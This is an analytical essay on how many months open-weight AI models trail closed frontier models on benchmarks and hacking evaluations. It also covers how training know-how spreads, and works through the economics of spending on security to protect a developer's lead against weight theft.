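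By December 3, the same calculation gave 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful to a developer because it measures how long no open-weight model matched Fable 5.1's score. Neither figure predicts how long Fable 5.2, the current leader with a score of 368, will stay ahead. Earlier delays ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which came out on December 1.

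The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading closed models between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It tested this by recalculating its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

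That standard is generous, because an open-weight model can meet it while probably still being behind. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. A developer that expects customers to see no difference after four months may therefore be underestimating its lead.

Test scores can also make an open-weight model look closer to the leading models than it is. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests without improving it as much at other work. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in April. The model was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included non-public tests.

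DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, scoring 90% to Opus 4.6's 91%. It was further behind on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, where it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

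The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the evaluator Arena had ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models at building the visible parts of websites. On Raschka's general index, the same model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. A joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models on hacking tasks.

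Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it did little to get the best out of the open-weight models.

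Customers may also need more than a high test score. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, contend that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement when it appeared in January 2025. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, matching test scores were a poor guide to lost sales in 2025 and are a better one now.

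The gap is wider for customers who want to run a model on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. This matters less to customers willing to let another company host the model.

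Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so their lead in research may be longer than these comparisons show.

### What staff carry in their heads

A developer's lead also depends on what its staff know about training the next model, such as which mixture of data worked or what to do when a training run becomes unstable. An engineer who changes jobs takes that knowledge along, and may save a rival from spending three months on an idea that doesn't work.

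When an engineer leaves for a competitor, the old employer can take back the laptop and close the account, but it cannot remove what the engineer remembers. Trade secret law generally lets people use their ordinary skill and experience in a new job, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The engineer must still keep the old employer's specific secrets, but xAI's failed suit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to hold the new employer responsible. Dividing knowledge among teams reduces what any one person can take, but it also leads researchers to repeat each other's mistakes because they cannot discuss their results.

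Higher pay may work better than either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. That makes it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep staff from leaving for poorer rivals, but not from moving between the two companies.

Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Researchers gossip, and once a company has shown that something is possible, others have a reason to invest in working out how. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

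Copying a leading developer's methods is not enough to match it, however. Epoch AI points out that a rival that learned a leading model's methods on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. It would also need the computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently cannot learn everything they need from other companies' work. The richest developers also learn from their rivals, by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

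Keeping a training method secret can be worth more than keeping any one set of weights secret. Suppose a method keeps a developer ahead for one extra month with each of its next four models, and each month ahead is worth $150 million. Keeping the method secret is worth $600 million. If the current model has two months of lead left, keeping its weights secret is worth at most $300 million. If rivals were going to discover the method themselves after two more models, the two secrets would be equally valuable.

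Whether a developer should guard its weights or its training method more closely depends on who might take them. Anyone with the hardware to run the model can use the weights immediately, but only a rival able to pay for a large training run can make full use of the method. A software firm protects its product and much of its know-how together by guarding its source code, but an AI developer has to guard the weights and the method separately.

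### When a lead pays for the model

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and, while it is ahead, earns $150 million a month after running costs. Assume for now that it earns nothing once a rival matches it. The developer needs a lead of 1,000 ÷ 150, or about 6.7 months, to recover the development cost. If security costs $10 million a month, the developer keeps $140 million a month and needs a lead of 7.1 months. If security costs $30 million a month, it needs 8.3 months.

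The table shows the profit or loss for different leads, in millions of dollars.

| Lead | No security cost | $10 million a month | $30 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −700 | −720 | −760 |
| 4 months | −400 | −440 | −520 |
| 6 months | −100 | −160 | −280 |
| 8 months | 200 | 120 | −40 |
| 10 months | 500 | 400 | 200 |

The length of the lead matters much more than the cost of security. Two extra months add $300 million before security costs, while security at $10 million a month costs $80 million over an eight-month lead. On these assumptions, a 64-day lead, like Fable 5.1's on Raschka's index, would recover less than a third of the cost. An eight-month lead, like the one CAISI measured, would make a modest profit.

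In practice, income does not stop on the day a rival catches up, because some customers stay out of habit or to avoid the inconvenience of switching. If the model still earned $50 million a month after that day, a four-month lead would bring in $600 million and the next eight months $400 million, so the developer would break even after a year. Open models' small share of revenue seems to fit this, but it does not show how much an overtaken model earns, because customers of closed developers may be paying for the newest models.

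Security can preserve a lead only until rivals would have caught up anyway. Suppose they would catch up after eight months, but a theft would end the lead after four and cost the developer $600 million in lost income. Spending $80 million on security that was certain to prevent the theft would be worthwhile if the chance of theft without it were above 80 ÷ 600, or about 13%. If security cost $30 million a month, the eight-month total would be $240 million and the threshold would rise to 40%. Real security only reduces the risk, so the true thresholds are higher.

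A shorter lead makes one-off spending harder to justify. If rivals will catch up after four months and a theft would end the lead after two, the loss is $300 million. Spending the same $80 million on a secure building would then be worthwhile only if the chance of theft were above 27%, unless the developer could also use the building for later models. Delay can cost more than the security. If new access rules delay the release by a month and rivals keep to their schedule, the developer loses $150 million.

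These sums cover only the developer's own money. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October 2026. If thieves published a closed model's weights in its first month, defenders would lose most of that time, but the developer's accounts would not include that loss. A developer that spends only what its own lead justifies may therefore spend too little to protect everyone else.
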